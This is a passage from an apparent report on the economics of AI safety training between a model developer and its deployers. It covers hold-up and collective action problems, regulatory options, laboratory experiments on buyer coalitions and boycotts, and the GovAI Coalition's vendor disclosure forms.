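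The access fee depends on the developer's bargaining power, φ, which is the share of a bank's gain from the model that goes to the developer. Each bank takes its rivals' deals as given, so it compares having the model with working without it while its rivals keep it.

### Why separate bargaining underpays the developer

Suppose that ten banks pay a flat subscription fee, that φ and ρ are both 0.5, and that one training example costs 1, whoever pays for it. As long as the banks still do some safety training themselves, the developer chooses the level

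*n* = (*m* × φ × ρ)^(1/(1 − ρ)),

which is 2.5², or 6.25. The level that would maximise the combined profit of the developer and the banks follows from the same formula without φ, and it is 5², or 25. The developer therefore chooses the joint optimum multiplied by φ^(1/(1 − ρ)), which in this case is a quarter of it.

If each bank's target is 8, the two outcomes compare as follows.

| | Separate fee bargaining | Joint optimum |
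|---|---|---|
| Developer's level, *n* | 6.25 | 25 |
| What it contributes to each assistant | 2.5 | 5 |
| What each bank adds | 5.5 | 3 |
| Safety level of each assistant | 8 | 8 |
| Total spending by developer and banks | 60.25 | 54 |

The assistants are equally safe in both cases, because the banks make up whatever the developer leaves out. The industry loses money, however, because ten banks each pay for training that the developer could have done once for all of them.

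The developer does not raise its spending from 6.25 to 25 because doing so would leave it 6.25 worse off. The extra 18.75 would save the banks 25 in total, but the developer receives half of any gain, so its fees would rise by only 12.5. Economists call this a hold-up problem, in which one side has to invest first and then share the gains with partners that did not share the cost.

The banks keep the other 12.5, so they could afford to cover the developer's loss. If each of them paid 0.9 in advance for the extra training, the developer would come out 2.75 ahead and each bank 0.35 ahead. Tsoy describes this as a collective action problem, in which the firms are together willing to compensate the developer but don't do so when they negotiate fees separately. By the same formulas, a bank that paid alone would raise the developer's level only from 6.25 to about 7.6. Olson predicted this kind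 of shortfall, which arises here because the bank's rivals would get nine tenths of the savings that the banks keep.

Separate bargaining falls further short of the joint optimum when general safety training transfers better and so helps every deployer more. If ρ were 0.6 instead of 0.5, the developer would choose about 18 per cent of the joint optimum, as long as the banks still did some of the training.

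The type of fee also affects the level of safety training. Developers usually charge by volume of use, as Qian, Mehra and Liu (2026) note in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*. A usage fee makes each extra sale more expensive for a bank, so the bank loses some business to its rivals. In Tsoy's model, if the banks' products are moderately similar, each euro the developer collects this way costs a bank about €1.23. The developer can then recover less of what its safety training is worth, so the level of training falls from 6.25 to about 4.1.

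### When the developer does all the safety work

The developer's return on safety training grows with the number of customers, because one round of training helps all of them. In the example, the developer's contribution to each assistant is a quarter of the number of banks. It would reach the banks' target of 8 with 32 banks or fewer, since the target falls somewhat as more firms compete. Beyond that point the banks contribute nothing themselves, and any shortfall by the developer makes their assistants less safe.

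Whether there is a shortfall then depends on two opposing forces. The developer still gets only the share φ of what its work is worth, which reduces its investment, but competition between the banks increases it. A bank with lower accident costs can win customers from the others, so each bank will pay for safety partly to keep up with its rivals. These payments reward the developer for investing, even though the industry as a whole gains nothing when customers merely move between banks.

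With subscription fees, the developer invests less than the joint optimum only if

φ < (2 − γ) / (2 + γ(*m* − 2)),

where γ measures how similar the firms' products are, from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. Tsoy does not state this threshold, but it follows from the paper's formulas for the two investment levels. For ten firms, it is 0.68 if γ is 0.1 and 0.25 if γ is 0.5.

A developer that gets half of the gains would therefore invest too little in safety when it serves ten firms whose products overlap only slightly, such as a bank, a hospital booking service and a travel agency. If accident costs halve whenever the safety level doubles, and ρ is still 0.5, its safety level would be about 18 per cent below the joint optimum. If it served ten moderately similar banks instead, it would invest about 59 per cent more than the joint optimum.

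The joint optimum here is the level of safety that maximizes combined profit, and the banks' customers would prefer a higher level. Tsoy also calculates market welfare, which adds what customers gain from cheaper and more plentiful services. By that measure, the developer serving ten moderately similar banks invests too little unless φ is above about 0.94. With φ at 0.5, it invests more than would maximize the industry's profit but about a third less than would maximize market welfare. A group of close rivals that negotiated safety levels purely for profit might therefore ask for less than the developer already provides.

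### Bargaining over price and bargaining over safety

Deployers that join forces will be tempted to ask for a lower price, since every member wants one and can easily check that it got one. Tsoy does not model a buyers' group, but the formulas can be applied to one that reduces φ. If the ten banks cut φ from 0.5 to 0.25, the developer's level would fall from 6.25 to about 1.6, and each bank would have to add 1.25 more examples to reach its target. The banks might still be better off because they would keep more of the gains, but there would be more duplication.

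Where the developer does all the safety work, the same cut would reduce its level of safety by 37 per cent and raise accident costs by 26 per cent, unless the banks started to train their own assistants. Negotiating the fee together could also lower safety investment, even if φ stayed the same. A bank that negotiates alone risks losing the model while its nine rivals keep it. If group talks failed, all ten would lose the model, so failure would hurt each bank less. With γ at 0.5, Tsoy's formulas imply that the group would pay a quarter as much for a given improvement in safety as its members would pay separately.

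Economists found similar effects in other supply chains well before anyone applied the idea to AI. Fumagalli and two co-authors (2014) model a producer that sells through competing retailers. When the retailers gain bargaining power, the producer invests less in quality, and consumers lose. The retailers may lose too, because they get a larger share of a smaller total.

However, this result depends on where the buyers' power comes from. Inderst and Wey (2011), in *Countervailing Power and Dynamic Efficiency*, argue that large buyers keep a supplier "more on his toes" and lead it to improve both price and quality. An earlier version, *How Strong Buyers Spur Upstream Innovation* (2005), attributes the effect to large buyers' better alternatives. A large buyer can credibly switch to another source of supply, and the value of that alternative determines what the supplier must offer. If the supplier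 then improves its product further, it does not have to share the extra gain with the large buyer as it would with a small one.

Tsoy's model supports part of this view. A rival developer or an open-weight model gives the banks a better fallback, so they pay lower fees, but the developer's best level of safety training does not change. This is because the fallback reduces the developer's profit by a fixed amount without changing its share of each further improvement. A group of banks could therefore test an open-weight model and use it to get a discount without weakening the developer's reason to invest, provided the developer still makes enough profit to stay in the market. But if the banks switched to the open-weight model, each would have to do all the extra training itself, and the result would be less safe wherever the developer had been doing more than the banks would do on their own.

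A group can avoid the problem by negotiating over safety directly. If the ten banks agree with the developer on a level of 25 *before* it starts training, and pay it enough to cover the loss, then φ affects only how they divide the money. They could negotiate a lower fee in the same contract without reducing safety, because the developer would already have committed to that level.

Buyers may also benefit from leaving the developer a generous share of revenue, if they settle the share in advance. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) models a developer and a deployer that agree how to split revenue and then take turns improving the product. The model concerns performance, but the logic also applies to safety that customers will pay for. If improvements cost the deployer twice as much as they cost the developer, a deployer that could dictate the split would still give the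 developer a third of the revenue. The deployer's profit would be a third higher than if it kept all the revenue, because the developer would have a reason to help improve the product. In Tsoy's model, each bank pushes for a low fee because it negotiates after the developer has spent its money, when a low fee can no longer discourage that spending.

Both ways of bargaining require buyers to know what the developer has done. Tsoy assumes that they can see *n* before they negotiate the fee. If they could not, the developer would get the same fee however little training it had paid for, and would have almost no reason to pay for any. The low disclosure scores that Wan and colleagues reported suggest that real buyers see much less than Tsoy assumes. Published test results would therefore let the price of access respond to safety, giving the developer a reason to invest in the model, and would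 also save each deployer the cost of its own tests.

### Audits, fines and subsidies

Tsoy also analyzes what a regulator could do, assuming it can enforce its rules perfectly. The effects of those rules depend on whether the deployers are still doing their own safety work.

| Measure | If deployers still add safety work | If the developer does it all | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited minimum for the developer | Less duplication; products get safer only if the minimum is very high | Products get safer if the minimum exceeds the current level | The developer may leave the market |
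| Minimum for the finished product | Safer if the minimum exceeds the deployers' target | Safer if the minimum exceeds the current level | Deployers may stop using the model |
| Higher fines for accidents | Safer | Safer | Lower profits, slower adoption |
| Subsidy for deployers' safety work | Safer | No effect unless it makes deployers start adding work | Public money |
| Subsidy for the developer's safety work | Less duplication, same safety unless the subsidy is very large | Safer | Public money |

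In the example with ten banks, an audited minimum of 25 would produce the joint optimum without any agreement between the banks. The banks would gain 12.5 and the developer would lose 6.25, a loss they would have to compensate in a voluntary contract. But no assistant would become safer unless the minimum exceeded 64, the point above which the developer's contribution would pass the banks' own target of 8. A group that wants safer products as well as lower safety costs would therefore have to ask for a minimum much higher than the one that maximises joint profit.

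A subsidy to the developer could address the collective action problem directly, and Tsoy suggests that the regulator could recover part of the money by taxing the developer and the firms. This amounts to making every bank pay its share of the 6.25 that none would pay alone. Qian and colleagues are more cautious about subsidies. In their economic model, one developer serves two competing firms that adapt its AI model with their own data. Subsidies for computing raise consumer surplus (the amount by which a product's value to customers exceeds its price) only if the costs of computing and preparing data are already low.

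In the same economic analysis, policies that strengthen competition on quality, such as action against misleading claims about AI products, always benefit consumers. They also raise the developer's profit and lower the profits of the firms that build on its model. Deployers may therefore have good reason to demand disclosure from developers while resisting it for their own products.

Standard contracts leave most accident costs with the deployer, so a group of deployers might ask the developer to take over some of them. Tsoy finds that if the developer takes over costs that the banks already bear, it raises the access fee to match, and investment in safety and everyone's profit stay the same. This result assumes that each bank and the developer negotiate the bank's own safety work along with the fee, which lets the developer insist on a minimum level of care. If so, a group that won a higher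 liability cap might be better protected against an unusually bad year, but it would pay for that protection through higher fees, and the developer would have no new reason to make the model safer.

Liability for harm that nobody currently pays for is more promising because it adds to the total cost of accidents. It usually leads to more safety training, except when training can hardly reduce the harm. In that case, the liability mainly cuts profits and sales, which leaves less reason to invest.

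### How a weak standard can make products less safe

In Tsoy's model, a safety standard never reduces the safety of the finished product. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) reaches a different conclusion for standards that apply only to deployers. Its model has one developer and one deployer, which agree on how to split revenue before either invests. The developer brings the technology to some level of safety, and the deployer can then raise it. Safer products earn more, but each side's costs rise with the square of the improvement it makes.

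In their numerical example, revenue equals the final safety level and an improvement of *x* costs *x*². If the two sides split the revenue equally and there is no regulation, the developer raises safety to 0.25 and the deployer adds another 0.25, for a final level of 0.5. Each makes a profit of 0.1875. The deployer would add 0.25 whatever level it received, so if the developer did nothing, the product would reach only 0.25 and the developer's income would fall.

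Suppose a regulator requires the finished product to reach a safety level of 0.49, just below the 0.5 that the market already delivers. The developer can then stop investing, because the deployer must bring the product up to 0.49 by itself. Doing so costs the deployer 0.2401 and earns it 0.245, which is barely enough to keep it in business. The developer also earns 0.245, without investing anything. Safety falls only slightly, but the deployer loses nearly all its profit. By the same formulas, a weaker requirement of 0.38 would reduce safety further, to 0.38.

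Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak standard has this effect whenever both sides receive a share of the revenue. They also find that standards for both sides can do the opposite. If the developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, safety doubles and each side's profit rises to 0.25. An informal promise could not achieve this, because once the developer had reached 0.5, the deployer would make more money by stopping at 0.75. The developer would expect this and invest less. Regulation binds both sides to the required levels, and an enforceable contract that named both levels could do the same.

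Tsoy attributes the difference between the two models to the earlier one's simplified costs and its lack of a direct account of competition and bargaining. The formulas show a more specific difference in how deployers add safety. In the earlier model, the deployer adds a fixed amount to whatever it receives, so without a standard, the developer's neglect would make the product less safe and reduce the developer's income. A standard removes that penalty. In Tsoy's model, banks aim for a fixed total level of safety and make up any shortfall whether or not a regulator requires it, so a standard below their target has no effect.

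How much work the developer leaves to the deployer also depends on how the developer is paid. In the earlier model, it receives a fixed share of revenue, which it keeps even if it pushes work onto the deployer, as long as the deployer does not walk away. In Tsoy's model, the developer negotiates the fee after the banks have seen how much work it has done, and they will pay less if it has left more to them. Real contracts lie somewhere between these cases. A large bank that renegotiates when a new model comes out can push the fee down if the developer has done too little, but a small deployer on a list price mostly cannot. A rule that binds only deployers is therefore a greater threat to small ones, which also gain more from a joint demand that the developer meet a minimum standard of its own.

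### Assumptions that affect the case for joint action

Neither model uses measured values for bargaining power or for how well safety training transfers, so the direction of the results is more trustworthy than numbers such as 6.25 and 25. Several of Tsoy's assumptions also affect the direction.

The firms in the main model are identical. In an extension with unequal firms, the 6.25 in the example stays the same under subscription fees, as long as every bank still adds some training of its own. But the extension does not show how a large bank and a small one should split a joint payment. Real groups would have to negotiate the split.

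The main model also has only one developer. Tsoy argues that competition would mostly lower fees and leave safety investment unchanged, but this holds only if customers find it costly to switch. If switching were free, developers would undercut each other until none earned enough to stay in the market. Easier switching gives buyers more leverage, but past some point it also removes the profits that fund safety investment.

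In Tsoy's analysis, having the model gives a firm only a modest advantage, never enough to drive a rival out of business. That may be true for a bank that uses the model in a customer assistant, but it is less likely to be true for software companies whose agents do day-long programming jobs.

Tsoy's main measure of welfare leaves out direct harm to consumers, such as a loss from bad financial advice for which the bank never has to compensate the customer. If training prevents most of this harm, including it raises both the best level of safety investment and the developer's shortfall from that level. The best level may not rise if much of the harm comes from accidents that training cannot prevent, because safer assistants attract more use, which leads to more of these accidents.

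The economic model covers errors that become steadily rarer with more training data and that cost the deployer money. It excludes catastrophic risks. A bank has little commercial reason to pay for safeguards against a stranger using the same AI model to plan an attack, because the attack would not cost the bank money. Even a fully united group of deployers would pay only for the safety that protects its members' profits.

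## Laboratory experiments on buyers who try to act together

The banks in these models work out what each choice would bring them and act on it. Real people also get angry, imitate each other and misjudge their chances. To see how much this matters, economists run small markets in laboratories, where participants play buyers or sellers and earn money that depends on everyone's choices. The experimenter sets the product's value to each buyer and its cost to the seller, and so knows when a buyer has turned down a profitable purchase. Buyers in these markets often refuse to buy when, according to the theory, they should. They also fail to coordinate in cases where it looks easy.

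### Boycotts after a price rise

Tyran and Engelmann (2005), in *To Buy or Not to Buy?*, studied boycotts in laboratory retail markets where sellers' costs went up. Sellers passed the increase on suddenly, and buyers often responded by boycotting. The boycotts did not hold prices down or leave buyers better off, and they prevented trades that would have benefited both sides.

The boycotts failed even when the design completely removed the collective action problem, so free riding was not the reason. In terms of the threshold game, the buyers could get as many refusals as they liked, and the sellers still did not give in. Perhaps sellers whose costs had actually risen had little room to cut their prices. A group of banks could meet the same obstacle if it asked a developer to delay every release by six months for outside testing. The developer might prefer to lose the banks' business, however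 loyal they were to each other. It would give up much less by publishing test results it already had.

Tyran and Engelmann conclude that buyers apparently boycotted to punish firms for price rises that seemed unfair. A buyer that enjoys punishing the seller benefits privately from refusing (the *a* of the threshold game), and may refuse even if it expects the boycott to fail. This makes refusals more common than if buyers cared only about profit, but it doesn't make the seller more likely to concede.

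### Holding back purchases

Buyers did better in *Buyer Concentration as a Source of Countervailing Power* (Engle-Warnick and Ruffle, 2006), an experiment with 122 economics and business students at Ben-Gurion University in Israel. Each of the 30 markets had one seller and either two or four buyers. In each of 30 rounds, the seller posted a price, and the buyers, in random order, chose how many units to buy, up to four each. Buyers could not make a counter-offer, talk to each other or see what the others had bought. Everyone knew all the costs and values.

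The standard theory says that nobody should hold back in such a market. In the last round a refusal cannot bring a lower price later, so a buyer should take every profitable unit. The same reasoning then applies to the round before, and so on back to the first. The seller should therefore charge the monopoly price throughout, 20 points above the competitive price, however many buyers there are. (A point here is a hundredth of the laboratory currency.)

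In half of the markets the seller knew the number of buyers, and the outcomes were as follows.

| | Two buyers | Four buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Median price, compared with the competitive price | 7 points below | 12 points above |
| Units held back, per buyer and round | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Profit per buyer and round | 84 points | 48 points |
| Seller's profit per round | 321 points | 414 points |

Each buyer would have earned 15 points a round at the monopoly price, so the buyers gained a lot by not being passive. However, about a quarter of the possible gains from trade were lost.

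Two buyers got a much lower price than four, although they were no more stubborn. To find out why, Engle-Warnick and Ruffle told the sellers in the other half of the markets only that they faced "a small number of buyers, but more than one". In those markets, the price difference was absent for the first 14 rounds. Engle-Warnick and Ruffle conclude that sellers who know they have only two buyers price cautiously because they expect to lose a lot of sales if they provoke the buyers. Actual refusals had much less effect, since one more lost sale lowered the seller's next price by less than half a point on average across all the markets.

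Caution explains the early rounds, but not why prices in the two-buyer markets later fell well below those in the four-buyer markets, when the sellers still did not know how many buyers they had. It also fits the point that buyers need not carry out a threat that the seller believes. If three banks account for 60 per cent of a developer's sales to banks, the developer may well make concessions before any of them refuses. Small deployers might get some of the same effect by negotiating through one representative, although nobody tested that here.

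In an earlier experiment, the number of buyers had a larger effect on how much they held back. *Some factors affecting demand withholding in posted-offer markets* (Ruffle, 2000) found that buyers held back more when there were fewer of them and when they received a smaller share of the gains. In one comparison of markets with two sellers, buyers in pairs held back seven times as many units as buyers in groups of four. The buyers in pairs also wanted twice as many units each, so it was cheaper for them to give one up. When Engle-Warnick and Ruffle removed this difference in units wanted from their own design, the difference in withholding disappeared.

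In *The Limits of Buyer Power*, Bruttel gave buyers a second way to put pressure on a monopolist. They could pay a new seller a higher price so that the seller would come back in later rounds. Buyers used both methods, but less often in large groups than in small ones. A bank does something similar when it pays extra for a model from a smaller developer with better disclosure, and other banks benefit if that developer stays in business.

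Whether a large buyer gets better terms than a small one can depend on the seller's costs. In *Do buyer-size discounts depend on the curvature of the surplus function?* (Normann, Ruffle and Snyder, 2007), one seller bargained with buyers of different sizes. Large buyers got discounts only if each additional unit cost the seller more to make than the last, as the theory predicts. Such a seller loses little when a small buyer leaves, because it stops making only its most expensive units, but when a large buyer leaves it also loses sales of units that are cheaper to make and more profitable. A developer that is short of computing capacity may be in this position. One with plenty of capacity can serve each extra customer at about the same cost, so a bank's size alone may not get it much better terms.

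### When buyers do not refuse

At the monopoly price, each student buyer at Ben-Gurion could refuse two of four units at no loss, because those units were worth exactly what they cost. In a two-buyer market, such refusals cut the seller's profit from 550 points to 400. Engle-Warnick and Ruffle contrast their results with a session that the economist Vernon Smith ran in 1981, in which each of five buyers wanted only one unit and had to go without if it refused. Nobody refused in 11 rounds, and the price reached the monopoly level by the fifth round.

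The buyers in Smith's session also did not know what the seller earned. *Strategic Buyers, Horizontal Mergers and Synergies* (Davis and Wilson, 2006) describes four other markets where buyers had no information about costs. Either of two buyers could have lowered the price substantially by holding back a single unit, but neither noticed. The buyers bought all but 10 of the 521 units on offer that were worth buying. In Davis and Wilson's own 40 markets, each with four sellers, large human buyers who knew the costs got lower prices than a computer program that always bought. The results varied widely between markets, so the outcome for any single coalition is hard to predict.

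A bank that drops a model entirely is more like a buyer in Smith's session than one at Ben-Gurion. But banks could agree on a partial refusal. Each could keep the model for its customer assistant, which it values, and postpone projects that barely pay for themselves. This would reduce the developer's sales while costing the banks little. The banks would also need some idea of how much those sales matter to the developer, and Davis and Wilson's example suggests they may not work this out by themselves.

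### Paying buyers to leave the group

In a group of experiments based on the theory of Rasmusen and colleagues, the seller can counter the buyers by paying them to sign agreements not to deal with a rival. Most of these experiments have two buyers, and one signature is enough to keep the rival out. Neither buyer can free ride in this setting, because if one signs, neither can buy from the rival, so the buyers only have to trust each other to refuse.

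*Naked exclusion in the lab*, by Boone, Müller and Suetens, reports an experiment in which 198 students in Copenhagen played such a game for 20 rounds. If both buyers refused, each got 500 points and the seller got 50. If at least one signed, each buyer got 165 points plus any payment it had accepted, and the seller got 500 points less what it had paid. Before any payments, exclusion therefore left each buyer 335 points worse off and the seller 450 points better off. The seller's gain was enough to compensate one buyer in full, but not both. The theory gives a different prediction for each way of making the offers.

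| How the seller makes its offers | Predicted exclusion rate | Predicted total payment |
|---|---|---|
| Same offer to both buyers at once | Anything from 0 to 100% | 0 to 450 points |
| Different offers to both buyers at once | 100% | 0 to 336 points |
| One buyer after the other | 100% | 0 or 1 point |

The logic of the last row is the same as for the developer that signs up buyers in turn without paying any of them. The first buyer knows that the seller can win over the second for 336 points, so it should sign for next to nothing. Sellers in Boone and colleagues' experiment excluded the rival more often when they approached buyers in turn, but they had to pay far more than a point, because buyers were more likely to sign when the payment was higher.

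People behave in much the same way in the ultimatum game, where one person proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other can reject the proposal, leaving both with nothing. Many people reject a small share. Because of this kind of pride, a developer that wanted to split a group of deployers would probably have to offer substantial discounts, but it could still split them.

### What talking changes

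Landeo and Spier (2009), in *Naked Exclusion: An Experimental Study of Contracts with Externalities*, let some pairs of buyers state their intentions before they decided. In theory, this should make no difference, since anyone can make a promise and nobody has to keep it. But when the seller had to make both buyers the same offer, pairs that could talk kept the market open more often, and sellers offered them more. Pairs that could not talk often failed to refuse together, although both would have gained by refusing.

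Letting the seller make unequal offers mattered mainly when the buyers could talk. Sellers then more often made one buyer a good offer and the other a poor one, and they excluded a rival more often than when offers had to be equal. *Exclusionary Vertical Restraints and Antitrust* (Landeo 2015) reviews these results and treats failures to coordinate between buyers who could not talk as a sign of how easily a seller can exclude a rival. If deployers can talk to each other but remain free to accept private discounts, the developer can still win one of them away from the group. They can prevent this by asking that any discount go to every member, as the theory of bribes recommends.

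Buyers also signed more often when a human seller chose the offer than when they knew it came from a computer, which repeated offers that human sellers had made in earlier sessions. Landeo suggests that a sales representative can evoke a sense of fairness and an urge to return a favour, while buyers have no such personal contact with the excluded rival. An account manager at a developer may therefore have more influence than the size of a discount would suggest.

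In *Exclusive Dealing and Market Foreclosure*, Landeo and Spier (2012) added a fourth participant to play the seller's rival. This participant earned money only if both buyers refused the seller's offers, and in some sessions could write to the buyers after they had seen those offers. The messages made it easier for the buyers to refuse together, and sellers responded with better offers. An outside testing organisation that needs a developer's cooperation could play a similar part for deployers.

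Secret offers hurt the seller in one experiment and helped it in another. In Landeo and Spier's 2008 working paper, secrecy made it harder for the seller to exclude rivals profitably. But Boone, Müller and Suetens (2009) found that unequal offers raised exclusion only if the seller made them in turn and in secret. Timing may explain the difference, since Landeo and Spier's sellers approached both buyers at once. A developer that approaches customers one at a time and asks each to keep its discount confidential is closer to the design in which secrecy helped the seller.

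Angela Smith's *An experimental study of exclusive contracts* (2011) varied the number of buyers and found no significant effect on how often the seller excluded the rival. The seller succeeded less often when it needed a larger share of the buyers to sign, and when the buyers could talk to each other. Larger groups did worse in the threshold game, but participants may not calculate their chances of being pivotal, and a laboratory market is too small to represent 100 banks. Smith's result for the required share is easier to apply. A developer that must win over most of its customers has a harder job than one that needs only a few, so deployers have a better chance of securing a term when a small number of refusals is enough.

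### Pledges with a refund

Free riding also occurs in experiments on *threshold public goods*. Each participant receives some money and decides how much to put into a common fund. If the fund reaches a set amount, everyone gets a benefit, including those who paid nothing. If it falls short, no one does, and contributors either lose their money or get it back, depending on the version. The version without a refund resembles a plain refusal, in which a buyer takes a loss even if too few others join, while the version with a refund resembles a conditional pledge.

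Croson and Marks (2000), in *Step Returns in Threshold Public Goods*, combined the results of earlier experiments and then ran their own to study the effect of the *step return*, the total value of the benefit to the group divided by the amount needed to secure it. In the example of the 100 banks, a published test would be worth €2 million and cost €200,000 to obtain, so its step return is 10. In theory a group can find a stable way to share the cost whenever the step return is above 1, but in practice people contribute more when it is higher. A new group of deployers would therefore do well to begin with a term that costs little to secure and is valuable to all members, even if some care more about another.

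List and Lucking-Reiley (2002) describe a model in which, under some assumptions about behaviour, a group whose contributions are refunded if it misses its target always secures a benefit that is worth the cost. Laboratory groups do not always manage this. A money-back guarantee protects contributors from loss but gives nobody a reason to contribute first, and Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021) point out that people who would all gain from a project can still fail to fund it under such a guarantee.

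Their remedy is a *refund bonus*. If the campaign fails, early contributors get their money back plus a little extra. In theory the bonus is never paid, because it attracts enough contributions for the campaign to succeed. In their experiments, bonuses raised the rate of successful campaigns by half or more. Bonuses for early contributors alone worked as well as bonuses for everybody and cost less. In an earlier experiment, Cason found that bonuses also helped when several projects competed for the same contributors, and that the gains exceeded the cost of the bonuses.

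The same device could strengthen a conditional pledge. In the group of 100 buyers, the expected gain of 0.8 from signing fell just short of a lawyer's fee of 1. A foundation could promise each early signer 0.5 if the pledge lapses. If the pledge has an even chance of lapsing, this adds 0.25 to the expected gain, raising it to 1.05, slightly more than the fee. The bonus is most useful at the start, when no buyer wants to sign first. It becomes less effective as more buyers sign, because the pledge is then less likely to lapse and each remaining buyer can more safely leave it to the others.

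Charities deal with the same problem by collecting large gifts before they open a campaign to the public. List and Lucking-Reiley cite three fundraising experts, who recommended raising 40 per cent, 33 per cent and "at least 20 percent" of the target beforehand. List and Lucking-Reiley tested large initial gifts and a promise of refunds in a real university campaign, and the initial gifts increased donations much more. The organisers of a pledge could sign up two or three large banks before approaching the rest.

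What members learn about each other's contributions also affects how much they give. In Croson and Marks's *Identifiability of Individual Contributions in a Threshold Public Goods Experiment*, groups did well when they saw only the total or saw who had given what, and did worst when they saw a list of individual contributions without names. Some deployers' contracts limit public statements about a developer, so an organiser may be unable to name those who have signed. The organiser can still publish how many have signed, but should avoid an anonymous list of what each has promised.

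### From student buyers to purchasing departments

The newest of these experiments dates from 2021. There appears to be no published experiment from 2023 to 2026 in which companies or procurement staff were asked to hold out together for contract terms, on AI or anything else. The evidence comes mostly from students playing for small sums. Buyers at Ben-Gurion earned about $17 on average, and participants in Copenhagen earned about €19 for an hour and a half.

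Buyers' readiness to refuse is the finding most likely to weaken outside the laboratory. A student who rejects an insulting offer loses a few cents and gets the satisfaction of refusing. A bank's purchasing manager who does the same gets little of that satisfaction and has to explain to the board why the bank's programmers have no model. The failures to coordinate are more likely to carry over. If two students with full information and no distractions fail to refuse together, 40 purchasing departments will not manage it without an organiser.

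In most of these markets, buyers were seeking lower prices. Like a published test, a lower posted price benefits every buyer, including those that never held back from buying. But buyers see at once whether a price has fallen, and a seller can lower it a little at a time. A developer could answer a demand for better testing with a vague promise that takes a year to check, and some members of the group might accept it as a victory.

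The buyers in the Copenhagen design were also final consumers who did not compete with each other, which matters most for the results on communication. Landeo and Spier's buyers kept their word partly because doing so was in their interest if the other buyer did too. Rival banks would have less reason to keep theirs. Until somebody runs the experiment with rival buyers, the finding that communication helps applies more safely to city governments than to banks.

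Field studies of consumers give little reason to expect boycotts to work better outside the laboratory. According to the University of Iowa's *Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave*, a shop often lost less than one visit a day after bad publicity about the retailer's conduct, and traffic almost always returned to normal within six weeks. Organised deployers should have more effect, because shoppers act alone and have no contract to renew.

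A boycott of toothpaste containing plastic microbeads is a closer parallel, because the manufacturers sold through shops. Doremus, Hamilton and Richards (2018) found that demand for the toothpaste fell during the boycott, but that the remaining customers became more sensitive to price. Shops responded with selective discounts, and sales rose just afterwards. A cloud company that resells a model could likewise cut its price while some banks were refusing to buy, and the developer would then lose fewer sales than the group had expected.

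## Two coalitions of public-sector buyers, in the United States and the Netherlands

Public bodies seldom compete with each other, so they should find it easier than rival banks to hold out together for better terms. Two groups have tried to make AI vendors more open. In the United States, members of the GovAI Coalition put the same questions to vendors. In the Netherlands, two organisations that deal with software companies on behalf of education and central government examined Microsoft's AI assistant and advised against using it until Microsoft had addressed four problems.

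The Dutch buyers got more from vendors than the American buyers did. Microsoft shortened how long it keeps certain data and described its data collection in more detail, while many vendors in the American scheme left the most important questions unanswered. But the two groups worked under different laws and wanted different things, so their methods may not fully explain the difference in results.

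### A coalition that asks common questions

In 2023, staff at the city of San José, California, asked companies how their products handled privacy and used data, but the companies were hesitant to answer. Officials elsewhere had the same complaint. San José called a first meeting in November 2023, and about 50 agencies took part, according to *Government AI Coalition*, the GovAI Coalition's page on its history. Kuehnert and colleagues later put the coalition at over 600 public-sector organisations, with more than 50 vendors also taking part. By August 2025, it had over 850 member agencies.

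Joining requires very little of an agency. San José chairs the coalition's board, which has seven other members, including San Diego, San Antonio and Colorado's Department of Revenue. The coalition mainly produces documents that any organisation may use, whether or not it has joined. In March 2024 it published an open letter to vendors and policymakers, templates for an agency's own AI policy, and a questionnaire for vendors called the AI FactSheet. It also offers a model vendor agreement with terms an agency can propose to a seller, and a hub where agencies can look for contracts to draw on. Olson would have expected a large member to provide most of such a public good, and a large city did start the coalition.

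The model agreement is the closest the coalition has to shared safety terms. But each agency still has to get a vendor to sign it, and a small town that asks alone has no more bargaining power than before.

The FactSheet has 23 open questions for the vendor, including what the system is for, what data it was trained on, how well it performs and whether anyone independent has tested it. A vendor can fill it in once for all its customers, because the coalition keeps completed forms in a public registry that agencies can search. Hundreds of vendors and more than 300 public bodies have used the form.

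According to Kuehnert and colleagues, vendors must submit a FactSheet before they can join the coalition or sell to its members. The coalition's reviewers mainly check that the form is complete, and leave each government to judge whether the answers are accurate or useful. Because a vendor can meet the requirement while revealing almost nothing, the rule falls short of a joint refusal to buy from companies that withhold information.

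### What vendors disclosed

Blaine Kuehnert, Nari Johnson, Ravit Dotan and Hoda Heidari examined how much the forms reveal. They collected the 39 FactSheets that vendors had submitted to the coalition by October 2025, including some that are not public. They also interviewed 19 people who write or read the forms, nine from vendors and ten from public agencies, for 60 to 90 minutes each.

Two researchers scored each form separately, using a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, and settled their differences by discussion. They scored four subjects: the product's intended use and its limits, the vendor's internal governance, training data, and testing. On each subject, a form got 1 point for little or no relevant information, 2 for partial disclosure and 3 for substantive disclosure.

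Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 forms got full marks on that question. On training data, 22 forms got the lowest score, ten got 2 points and seven got 3. One low-scoring vendor wrote that it had trained its system on "tens of thousands of images" but did not say what they showed. A better answer said the data came from old project files in municipal permit departments, but did not say which municipalities.

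Twenty-one of the 39 forms contained no performance results. In 18 of those, the vendor mentioned a measure such as accuracy but gave no number for it. The numbers other vendors gave were often hard to use. One company claimed 90 per cent accuracy in internal tests that it did not describe. Another claimed to cut the time for writing a report by 70 to 90 per cent, which is useful to know but does not measure whether the reports are correct. None of the vendors had tested its product on publicly available data, so an agency could not compare two products by their scores.

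These vendors chose to take part in a disclosure scheme, so other vendors may well disclose less. The exact counts depend partly on the research team's judgement about which of the 23 questions belonged to which part of the rubric. Still, the team partnered with the coalition's leaders and had no obvious reason to make the FactSheet look bad.

### Why the forms revealed so little

Some vendors treated the FactSheet as advertising. A city may first come across a small company in the coalition's registry, and one vendor wanted as many people as possible to see its entry. Officials did not always object. One city's finance specialist reported not caring how a product worked, only how it solved the problem.

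Other vendors worried that competitors would read their answers, because American public bodies have to release many of their records on request. One vendor said it would keep its methods off the form because they gave it an edge. Published answers help every buyer, but a group of buyers that asks for them should expect vendors to leave out whatever rivals could use. Asking for answers in confidence would not fully solve the problem for an American city, because a records request might still force the city to release them.

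The remaining reason, and the most important one for safety terms, is that many of the vendors are integrators. They told the researchers that they could not describe the training data or workings of a model like GPT-4 because its developer had not told them. Punzi and colleagues met the same obstacle in their hiring system. A coalition cannot get this information from integrators that do not have it, however firmly it insists.

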